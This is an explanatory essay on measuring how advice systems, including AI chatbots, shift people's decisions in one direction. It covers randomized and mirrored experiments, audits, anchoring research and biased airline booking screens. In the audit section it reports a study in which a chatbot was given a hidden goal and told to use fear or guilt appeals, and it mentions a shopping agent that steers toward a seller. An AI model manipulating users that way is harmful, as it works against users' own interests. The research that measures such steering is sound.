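# Measuring directional drift in human decisions made with AI advice

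## What directional drift is and how it can be measured

A decision-support system is software that recommends an option and leaves the choice to a person. Judges, doctors, shoppers and investors use such systems, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot what to buy. A system's mistakes may vary in direction and partly cancel out, or its advice may lean slightly in the same direction every time.

Suppose a bank offers its customers an investment adviser. Five funds would suit a typical customer about equally well, and one of them is the bank's own. The adviser recommends the bank's fund to one customer because the minimum deposit is low, and to the next because the manager has a long record. Both reasons are true, and an inspector who read the recommendations one at a time would approve them all. But 46 of every 100 customers choose the bank's fund, compared with 40 if the adviser had no stake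 in their choice. Nobody can say which six customers the adviser moved, so the inspector can detect the shift only in the total.

Something similar happened at the American brokerage Charles Schwab, whose robo-adviser builds and manages portfolios automatically. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that three Schwab subsidiaries had agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges over how the product divided client money. Between March 2015 and November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of client assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022), and Schwab profited by moving that cash to its affiliate bank. Holding some cash is normal, so a single account would not have looked unusual. But Schwab's internal analyses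 showed that the allocation would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. The case differs from that of the bank's adviser because Schwab's software managed the money itself, and clients did not accept its advice item by item.

### Tilt, uptake and drift

Directional drift is a systematic shift of many decisions toward one side, compared with what the same kind of people would have decided without the advice or with other advice. It occurs only when the advice leans to one side and people follow it. Tilt is the lean in the advice itself, whether or not anyone acts on it. Uptake is how far people's decisions move in response to the advice. For numerical estimates, psychologists measure uptake as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their initial estimate and the advice. The deployer, the company or body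 that puts the system in front of users and sets its instructions, can change the tilt with a line of text but has much less control over uptake.

The bank's six points can arise as follows. A neutral adviser would recommend the house fund to 50 of every 100 customers who consult it, and this one recommends it to 70, a tilt of 20 points. A recommendation raises a customer's chance of choosing the fund by half, that is by 50 percentage points, so the tilt adds 10 points among the customers who read the advice. Only 60% of customers read it. Across all customers the drift is therefore 6 points:

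drift ≈ share of users reached × average effect on those reached

The same 6 points could come from a small effect on nearly everybody or a large effect on a few people. An evaluator who knows only the total cannot tell which, and the difference matters if those few are, say, the oldest customers.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The bank's records might show that 40% of customers chose the house fund in the year before the adviser arrived and 46% in the year after. This is weak evidence that the adviser had any effect, because the bank may have cut the fund's fees or interest rates may have moved. Comparing customers who used the adviser with those who did not is no better, because people who go to the bank for advice probably already liked the bank. The house fund may also have been the best choice for many customers, and the adviser may have told them so. In that case the advice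 caused the shift, but the shift is not evidence of a lean.

Advertising research shows how badly self-selection can distort such comparisons. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook to get a reliable estimate of each campaign's effect. It then tried to reproduce those estimates without randomization, by comparing users who had seen an ad with users who had not and adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. In the experiments, the median campaign raised early steps such as page views by 29%, middle steps such as filling a basket by 18%, and final outcomes such as purchases by 5%. The better of the two adjustment methods gave 83%, 58% and 24%. Facebook's delivery system targets people likely to respond to an ad, and the adjustments could not correct for that. Few evaluators of an advice system will have 5,000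 facts about each user, so there is little reason to expect their adjustments to be more accurate.

### What random assignment solves

Random assignment addresses this problem. The evaluator randomly assigns people either to receive the advice under test or to join a control group that does not receive it. Assignment doesn't depend on loyalty to the bank or taste for risk, so on average the groups differ only in the advice. Both groups are also observed over the same year, so changes in fees and interest rates affect both. Athey and Imbens (2016) explain in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that the researcher's control over assignment eliminates selection bias.

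An unaided baseline is the decisions of comparable people who got no advice, and not every control group provides one. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with such a baseline. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they were randomly assigned to discuss the question with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or no one. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. Without the group that got no advice, the experiment could not have shown whether the two kinds of advice had equal effects or no effect.

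In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot on 10,101 people with questions about public policy, finance and health. The control group read information cards that also argued for one side, so the study measures how much more the chatbot moves people than one-sided cards do. This is a sensible comparison, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's full effect. The choice of control also affects how to interpret the results, since the chatbot looked weakest in health, where the cards worked unusually well.

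Some people in the advice group will never open the advice. Excluding them would reintroduce self-selection, because people who read advice differ from those who do not. The standard remedy is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the randomly assigned groups, whether or not each person read the advice. For the bank this effect is 6 points, which is the right figure for drift because drift concerns all users. To get the effect on those who read the advice, the evaluator divides 6 points by the share who read it, 60%, which gives 10 points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the reasoning by splitting people according to how assignment changes what they receive. The division is valid only if offering advice has no effect on people who ignore it, and if nobody avoids the advice because the experimenter offered it. Athey and Imbens stress that random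 assignment does not guarantee the first condition. They also warn that an intention-to-treat effect may not hold in other settings. If a larger share of people read the advice after launch than in the trial, the trial's figure will be too low.

A trial can also mislead when one person makes many decisions. For example, it may randomly select the cases in which a judge sees a computer's risk score. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) considered what happens if judges pay more attention to a score the more often they see it. A judge who sees it in half of the cases then follows it less than one who sees it in all of them, so the trial understates the effect of full adoption. If judges instead pay less attention to "high risk" warnings as they see more of them, the trial overstates the effect. Assigning each judge to see the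 score in every case or in none would avoid both errors. Raji and Liu derived these results from assumed models of behaviour and from simulations, so the size of the error in a real court is still unknown.

### Separating direction from advice: the mirrored design

Even a clean comparison with an unaided baseline does not rule out innocent explanations for customers moving towards the bank's house fund. The advice may have been good, or any conversation about funds may bring the house fund to mind. A mirrored design also randomises which side the advice favours. One arm (a randomly formed group) gets an adviser that argues for the house fund, a second gets an adviser that argues against it, and a third gets no advice. The fund is no better for customers in the first arm than for those in the second, so its merits cannot explain a difference between them.

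Write *A* for the share choosing the house fund in the arm with advice in favour, *B* for the share in the arm with advice against, and *C* for the unaided baseline. Assume that receiving advice at all changes the share by *h*, and that its direction adds *d* in one arm and subtracts *d* in the other. Then *A* = *C* + *h* + *d* and *B* = *C* + *h* − *d*. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives

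effect of direction: *d* = (*A* − *B*) / 2

effect of having advice at all: *h* = (*A* + *B*) / 2 − *C*

Suppose there are three groups of 100 people, and 60 choose the house fund after advice in favour of it, 30 after advice against it, and 40 with no advice. The effect of direction is (60 − 30) / 2 = 15 points. The two advised groups average 45, so having advice at all adds 5 points. An evaluator who ran only the group advised in favour and the group with no advice would report a 20-point effect and attribute all of it to the direction of the advice.

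With so few people, chance alone can produce sizeable differences. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the interval is about 8 to 22 points for the effect of the advice's direction and about −7 to 17 for the effect of having advice at all. Only the first interval excludes zero, so the example is clear evidence that direction matters but leaves open whether having advice has any effect.

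Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, provide a simple real case. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Before answering, participants read an argument either for or against pushing, both of which ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Of those who read the argument for pushing, 70% thought it was right, compared with 27% of those who read the argument against. Half the difference is 21.5 points, a very large effect of direction. There was no unaided group, so *h* is unknown. The researchers also excluded everyone who could not recall afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice are presumably more likely to forget it, so 21.5 points is probably somewhat too high as an intention-to-treat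 effect.

The estimator can mislead because it treats a push in one direction as equal in strength to a push in the other. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now an old model. On topics that liberals tend to favour, the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. The liberal version had little further effect, while the conservative version had a large effect in the opposite direction. Among Democrats, the estimated shifts toward the conservative side, relative to the neutral chatbot, were 0.01 with the liberal version and 1.44 with the conservative one, on the scale of the statistical model. The two formulas turn these numbers into a directional effect of about 0.7 and a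 general effect of about 0.7, neither of which describes what happened in either group. Reporting the results for all three groups alongside the formulas is an easy way to address this. The result also shows that a chatbot with no partisan instruction is a poor substitute for a baseline of people deciding without AI.

### How many people it takes

The number of people an experiment needs depends on how small a drift it should be able to find and on how much individual results vary. The measure of variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average. For a yes-or-no choice scored 1 or 0 and split evenly, every result lies half a unit from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Evaluators commonly ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists. They pair this with a 5% two-sided test, which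 raises a false alarm, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty when there is no effect. With two groups of equal size, Athey and Imbens's formula then comes to

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

The effect enters as a square, so halving the drift quadruples the experiment. For a choice near 50%:

| Drift to detect | People per group, advice against no advice | People per arm, mirrored design |
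|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 | about 25 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 | about 400 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 | about 9,800 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because the mirrored arms differ by twice the drift, and doubling a difference cuts the required sample size to a quarter. With 25 people, the formula is only a rough guide. This reduction applies only to estimating the effect of the advice's direction. Estimating the effect of having advice at all still requires a large unaided group.

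Drift is harder to detect when few users read the advice. If advice moves its readers by 10 points but only one user in ten reads it, the drift is 1 point, and an experiment on all users needs 39,000 people per group, compared with about 400 for an experiment on readers alone. Drift is harder still to detect in outcomes measured in money. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, and the median confidence interval for the return on the advertising was over 100 percentage points wide. Most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, the formula gives a sample size of about 630,000 people per group to detect a 5% change in sales. A deployer with millions of users can run a test that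 large, but an outside researcher almost never can, and a small study that finds no drift often rules out only a huge drift.

### Output audits and outcome audits

An output audit tests the advice without studying the people who receive it. The auditor sends prepared questions to a system and examines its answers. The method is older than chatbots. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to human financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. The advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already held a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. With software, an auditor can repeat such tests thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which makes output audits the best tool for finding tilt in advice.

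An audit can detect tilt only under the conditions it tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes an audit of five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. The largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list. If an auditor of the bank's adviser always listed the house fund first, they could easily mistake this effect for favouritism. The paper recommends using several question formats and a planted control, which is a known difference that the test should detect.

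An output audit also cannot measure uptake, and guesses about uptake can be badly wrong. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the public worked through the scenarios, some with one of those models and others, the control group, with whatever they would normally use at home. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of these conversations, partly because people described the symptoms incompletely. People also left many of the correct suggestions out of their own answers. Those using a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. A strong tilt in an audit could likewise produce only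 a slight drift in decisions, because the tilt may appear less often in real conversations and people may not adopt the advice that carries it.

Simulated users are not an adequate substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real participants and only weakly predicted how the real participants would do. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses synthetic shoppers to study whether a shopping agent could favour a seller through the questions it chooses to ask the customer. An auditor who read only the final recommendations would miss this influence. Because the test includes no human behaviour, it shows that such influence is possible, but its effect on real shoppers is still unknown.

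An outcome audit measures what people decide after receiving the advice. Akbulut and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same conversations and got different results. They gave a chatbot a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained such a technique when it was told to use them, against 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy questions.

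Outcome audits also have limits. If the experimenters wrote the tilt themselves, the result shows how people respond to it, but not whether any deployer uses one like it. Results also depend on who takes part. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Even a well-measured drift does not prove that anyone did wrong. If the bank's fund really is the better one, the six extra customers in every hundred who chose it got good advice. Steering is influence toward an end other than the person's own, by means that would be less effective if the person understood them. To establish steering, the evaluator has to know what the customers wanted and understood, which a count of their choices does not record.

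## Anchoring and advice-taking experiments

Psychologists have measured uptake of advice for three decades, mostly with a simple method called the judge-advisor experiment. The "judge" makes an estimate, and the "advisor" supplies a second opinion. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, credits Sniezek and Buckley with introducing the method in 1995 to separate the effect of advice from the social interaction that usually surrounds it.

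A participant first estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, without help. The experimenter then shows the participant an adviser's estimate, and the participant keeps or revises their original estimate. Often there is no adviser, and the advice is a computer-generated number or an answer from an earlier experiment. This setup is artificial, but the experimenter knows both the advice and what the participant thought before seeing it, whereas a bank rarely knows what its customers thought before they saw advice.

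These three numbers give the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 300 km, sees advice of 400 km and revises the guess to 340 km. The weight is 40 / 100 = 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. If the advice had been 200 km and the revised guess 260 km, the weight would also be −40 / −100 = 0.4.

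### What the weight of advice leaves out

When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, but such advice can still have an effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident even when they did not change their answer.

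When the advice is close to the first guess, small revisions produce extreme weights. Someone who guesses 300 km, sees advice of 302 km and settles on 310 km has a weight of 5. Researchers therefore tend to discard close cases and truncate the remaining weights at 0 and 1, and these choices affect the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, put the weight of a human expert's advice at 0.44 after dropping cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and truncating the rest. A regression that fits final forecasts as a mixture of first forecasts and advice gave 0.55.

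Truncation also sets the weight to zero whenever someone moves away from the advice. Suppose the advice is 10 km above two people's estimates, and one person raises their estimate by 4 km while the other lowers theirs by 4 km. The true average weight is 0, but the truncated average is 0.2. Random revisions could therefore look like advice-taking. This probably matters little in most studies, because most revised estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

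A more serious fault is that people who respond to advice very differently can have the same average. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick had found such a mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. But when Love and colleagues had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a long series of displays, each with a machine's recommendation, simple averaging described most people best. The difference matters when people have to turn an estimate into a choice. If three in ten people adopt a product recommendation outright, three in ten buy the product, but if everyone moves 30% of the way toward it, perhaps nobody moves far enough to buy it.

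### How much weight people give to advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. The figure was 32% when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

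Psychologists usually take such figures as a sign that people give advice too little weight. The average of two equally accurate, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so the sensible weight is about 50%. This benchmark assumes that the adviser is as accurate as the person advised and has no directional bias. The most notable finding for drift is that advisers whom experimenters presented as poor still had two thirds as much influence as those presented as good. It is less clear whether people respond to the advice's actual accuracy, because Bailey and colleagues could determine that accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of their joint analysis.

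Under a neutral description, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts and ratings. Much commercial advice is of the second kind, so the overall average may understate its influence. However, some studies with small effects appear to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figure for high-quality advisers from 48% to 41%. The meta-analysis also covers only numerical estimates, and in 111 of the 129 samples people met the adviser through a computer, so a weight of 39% should not be read as a forecast for conversations about personal choices. In the lottery experiment of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, for example, advice did not change donations.

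### Anchoring and useless advice

One explanation for why people move a third of the way toward an adviser they have reason to think gives poor advice is anchoring, in which a number pulls a judgment toward it merely because it was seen first, even when it carries no information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) made the idea famous with an experiment that Jason Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* The experimenters rigged a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 so that it stopped at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

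A 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the answers, a ratio of 36%. That is close to the average weight people give real advice, but the comparison is rough because participants in the wheel experiment had not committed to a first estimate. People who have done so may be harder to influence.

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) brought anchoring into the judge-advisor experiment. In its four experiments, participants moved toward advice even after being told it was useless. This alone does not prove anchoring, because they might have moved on purpose. Some researchers think judges follow advice slightly out of courtesy, to keep an adviser willing to help, and some participants may not have believed the advice was useless. In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010)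 presented the advice as random numbers from a computer, so participants had no adviser to be polite to. They still gave the numbers some weight, which he attributed partly to a mistaken belief that the numbers had some validity.

The 2017 experiments by Schultze and colleagues controlled for how much people intended to use the advice. People still moved toward it, so deliberate use did not explain all of the movement. The reported size of this unintended effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. The effect would therefore also occur with good advice, where it is hard to detect because people have good reason to move in the same direction.

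In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, separated the influence of advice from that of anchoring by presenting the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchor less weight than the advice, but it still shifted their final judgments systematically. The size of the shift was related to people's confidence only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that the anchor shifted their judgments even though they did not consider it informative. Whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer made no difference.

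A warning that an adviser is unreliable should therefore reduce its influence without removing it. The remaining influence mostly adds noise if the useless numbers are too high as often as they are too low, but it shifts decisions in one direction if one party chooses all the numbers.

### Is following an AI's advice anchoring?

Some researchers use the word anchoring much more broadly, for people's tendency to go along with an AI that is wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat the AI's decision as an anchor that keeps a person from exploring alternatives. They give this a precise meaning. In their model a person chooses between two answers by combining the evidence, the AI's output and a prior belief:

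P(answer | evidence, AI output) ∝ P(evidence | answer)^α × P(AI output | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief correctly, assuming the evidence and the AI's output are independent given the answer. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the person treats the AI's output as stronger evidence than it is.

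In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match that figure. They then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the 36 test cases, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. The researchers concluded that time helps people adjust away from an anchor.

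For the second experiment, they trained the AI without three facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. This lowered its accuracy to about 60%, but they again told the workers it was 85%. One group worked without the AI. The others saw its predictions under various time limits, and some of these groups got more time for low-confidence predictions. When the AI was wrong, the unaided group did better than every group that had the AI, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring did harm. Showing people the AI's confidence and giving them the extra time helped them reject wrong predictions when the AI was unsure, but overall accuracy was roughly the same under all the arrangements.

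Collins objects that none of this shows a bias, because the workers had good reason to believe that the AI was right 85% of the time, and a reasonable person follows such an adviser. A calculation supports him. Suppose a worker initially thinks a case has a 40% chance of a fail, and the AI predicts a fail. The worker's odds of a fail are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An AI that is right 85% of the time multiplies them by 85/15, which gives 3.8 to 1, or a 79% chance of a fail, so the worker should switch to predicting a fail. If the AI is right only 58% of the time, the multiplier is 58/42 and the chance of a fail is 48%, so the worker should still predict a pass, by a narrow margin. β equals 1 in both cases, so only the stated accuracy misleads the worker.

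Collins also points out that the AI groups beat the unaided group on the cases where the AI was right, and that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones. Collins adds that the experiments record only agreement or disagreement, so they cannot show whether people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

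Collins is right about these two experiments. To show that β exceeds 1, the researchers would have needed to know how much weight the workers thought the AI deserved, and the researchers had inflated that weight themselves. But his argument does not apply to the useless-advice experiments, in which people had no reason to defer to the advice and still shifted their answers. Both trust and anchoring probably lead people to follow an AI, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

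A customer who sensibly trusts a tilted adviser drifts as far as one who is anchored on it, but the remedies differ. Accurate information about the adviser should correct misplaced trust, though it will leave some of the anchoring. Collins thinks that people usually give AI too little weight, and he cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a good argument for giving AI more weight when its errors have no particular direction, but when they do, giving it more weight also increases the drift.

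### Pathologists with AI suggestions

Most judge-advisor studies ask students or online workers questions that don't matter to them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 practising pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, on the routine task of estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The estimates came from a working detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

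A regression gave the experts' own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Overall, the AI's advice reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also counted how often the AI changed an expert's judgment on whether a sample reached 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be due to chance, but the results show that a lower average error does not guarantee better decisions at a threshold.

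Rosbach and colleagues call the weight of 0.44 an anchoring effect, but Collins's objection applies here too, since the AI was informative and the experts had reason to use it. The study also had no group that made both estimates without AI, since everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. The experts' second estimates might have been closer to the truth even without AI, and therefore closer to the estimates of an AI that is often right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also moved toward the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though less strongly. But 0.44 may somewhat overstate how much they took up the AI's advice.

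This is at least consistent with other work on doctors. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave British general practitioners descriptions of fictional patients and the output of an established cancer-risk calculator. Despite their expertise, the doctors on average gave the calculator about as much weight as their own judgment, and its influence did not fall much when the two conflicted.

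### From weight to direction

None of these weights measures drift, because the weight of advice shows how far people move toward advice but not whether it raises or lowers their estimates. A flat-buyer who moves 40% of the way toward every valuation from an estate agency's tool has a weight of advice of 0.4. If the tool's valuation is £10,000 above the buyer's own estimate for one flat and £10,000 below it for the next, the buyer goes up by £4,000 and then down by £4,000, so the average change is zero. If the tool's valuation is £10,000 above the buyer's estimate every time, the buyer's estimates rise by £4,000 on average, though the weight of advice is still 0.4.

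To measure direction, the evaluator first decides which side counts as positive, usually the side that benefits the deployer. The signed shift is the revised estimate minus the first estimate, and its average over many decisions is how far people moved toward that side. Dividing by the average size of the gap between advice and first estimate puts it on the same scale as the weight of advice:

signed weight = sum of (revised − first) / sum of |advice − first|

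The vertical bars mean that every gap counts as positive in the denominator, whichever way it points. The signed weight can be applied to four flats, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

| Valuations relative to the buyer's first estimates | Share of the gap the buyer moves | Average weight of advice | Average signed shift | Signed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +10, −10 | 40% every time | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
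| +10, +10, +10, −10 | 40% every time | 0.4 | +2 | 0.2 |
| +10, +10, +10, +10 | 40% every time | 0.4 | +4 | 0.4 |
| +10, −10, +10, −10 | 60% upward, 20% downward | 0.4 | +2 | 0.2 |

In the last row the valuations are evenly balanced, yet the buyer drifts upward by listening more to high ones. The algebra behind this is short. Write *w* for the weight a person gives to a piece of advice and *g* for the signed gap between the advice and the first estimate. Then

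average signed shift = average *w* × average *g* + covariance of *w* and *g*

The covariance is positive when people give more weight to advice that points to the positive side. An evaluator who looks only at the signed weight can't tell whether the advice leans to one side or people are more receptive to advice on that side, so the gaps and the weights need to be inspected separately. Normalised versions of the weight of advice add a further problem if they use absolute distances. Rosbach and colleagues used one for part of their analysis, and they acknowledge that it loses the direction of change. On such a measure, someone who starts at 30, sees advice of 40 and moves to 26 scores 0.22, as if they had moved towards the advice, although the ordinary weight is −0.4.

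Even a positive signed shift may reflect good advice. Suppose buyers think a flat is worth £190,000, an honest tool would give £200,000, and the agency's tool gives £205,000. If buyers give the advice a weight of 0.4, they raise their estimate to £196,000, a signed shift of £6,000. The honest tool would have raised it to £194,000, so only £2,000 of the shift is due to the tilt. This equals the weight times the tilt (0.4 × £5,000), provided that people give both tools the same weight.

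Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt found that people give less weight to advice that is very near their own estimate or very far from it. But people still moved further in absolute terms the more distant the advice was, so exaggerating the advice still increased its effect. An evaluator can avoid assuming a constant weight by randomly assigning people to the honest tool or the tilted one, or by using a mirrored design, and comparing their final estimates directly.

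The pathology study examined errors rather than a consistent bias, and it used a balanced set of images so that the AI overestimated some and underestimated others. If an AI instead overstated every percentage by 10 points, and experts gave its advice a realistic weight of 0.44, an expert who would correctly have judged a sample to contain 22% tumour cells would say about 26%, which is over the threshold for sequencing. The test might then miss a mutation because the sample held too little tumour DNA. No single estimate would look strange, because unaided experts were off by 14 points on average.

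Biased advice may have more influence when it is consistent. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* models people who receive biased advice with varying amounts of random error. The noisier the advice, the more the simulated people rely on their prior beliefs, so a noisy adviser moves them less than a consistent one with the same bias. The result comes from a simulation rather than human subjects, but it suggests that software may produce more drift than an equally biased human adviser because its advice varies less.

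## Software built to favour its owner or sponsor: airline screens and opioid alerts

Laboratory experimenters know which way the advice leans because they wrote it, but outsiders usually have to guess with commercial software. In two older cases, however, regulators and prosecutors established who stood to gain. Airlines owned the screens on which travel agents looked up flights, and an opioid maker paid for prompts in doctors' record-keeping software. Neither case produced a published randomized trial, so every estimate of the drift has other possible explanations.

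### How the screens favoured their owners

In 1976 United Airlines and American Airlines began putting terminals connected to their own reservation systems, Apollo and SABRE, in travel agents' offices (Duliba, Kauffman and Lucas, *Appropriating Value From CRS Ownership in the Airline Industry*, 1999). An agent entered a route and a time, and the screen listed flights on many airlines, including the owner's competitors, which later paid a fee for each booking. Airlines offered many more fares after the US government deregulated air travel in 1978, and agents came to depend on the lists. By 1983 agencies with such systems accounted for nearly 90% of the airline revenue booked by agents, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US General Accounting Office. SABRE and Apollo together handled 70%.

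*Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), GAO testimony to Congress, describes how reservation systems ranked flights. Nonstop flights ranked above one-stop flights, direct flights above connections, and departures near the requested time above the rest. Until November 1984, the airlines that owned the systems typically also gave their own flights preference. Suppose a passenger wants to leave at 9:00, and a rival has a nonstop flight at 9:00 while the owner has one at 9:40. A biased list puts the owner's flight first, although a neutral list would start with the rival's. Both flights are on the screen and the later one is a sensible suggestion, so the passenger has little reason to complain.

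The order mattered because agents seldom read far. Duliba and colleagues cite research showing that by 1983 agents booked over 70% of flights from the first screen, and later estimates of 90% to 95%. These figures do not measure the bias, since a neutral list would also put the most convenient flights on the first screen. But they show how few bookings a flight could expect if the system moved it to the second screen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System*, many agents reportedly sold from the first screen or even the first line, and most passengers were said to accept the first flight the agent read out for the time they wanted.

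In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, adopted rules requiring the systems' owners to remove bias from their displays, share the marketing data the systems generated, and stop charging some airlines higher booking fees than others. The rules took effect that November.

### Attempts to size the effect

American reported that installing SABRE in the first 200 travel agencies brought in an extra $20.1 million of passenger revenue a year, according to the business-school case *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*. That is about $100,000 per agency, but the figure depends on what American assumed those agencies would have sold without SABRE.

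A 1983 analysis for United estimated that equipping an agent with Apollo, instead of another airline's system, produced a gain of 13% of revenue. United later objected that this figure combined the tickets it gained by automating an agent with the tickets it avoided losing to a competitor's system. Counting only the tickets gained roughly halved the estimate. Both figures can be right because they use different baselines. The 13% figure compares two screens biased in opposite directions, like the two arms of a mirrored design, while the lower figure compares an agent who has Apollo with one who has no airline's system. But agents were not randomly assigned to Apollo, so neither figure isolates the screen's effect.

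The parties also disagreed about how much of the gain survived after the rules took effect. Consultants for 11 competing airlines assumed that half did, and United assumed that none did. GAO called both adjustments arbitrary and declined to give its own estimate. It recommended that the Department of Transportation study individual travel agents who used different systems after the rule change.

The economists Franklin Fisher and Kevin Neels studied display bias for an antitrust suit that Continental Airlines brought against American and United. Their paper, *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), concentrates on the "bias period" before the 1984 rules. Both a damages claim and a measurement of drift require an estimate of how many tickets each airline would have sold from a neutral screen. Data from the bias period alone include no bookings from the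 same screen without its bias, so the estimate has to come from a model or from agents on other systems.

The Transportation Department had followed GAO's recommendation with its *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988). Rezendes reported the study's main figures to Congress. The table lists them beside the earlier estimates, but the percentages don't all have the same base.

| Who made the estimate | Owner's extra revenue before the rules | After the rules |
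|---|---|---|
| Airlines that owned systems, as reported in 1988 | 9% to 24% | 9% to 15% |
| Transportation Department | no estimate | 12% to 40% |
| Consultants for competing airlines | 13% | half of that, by assumption |
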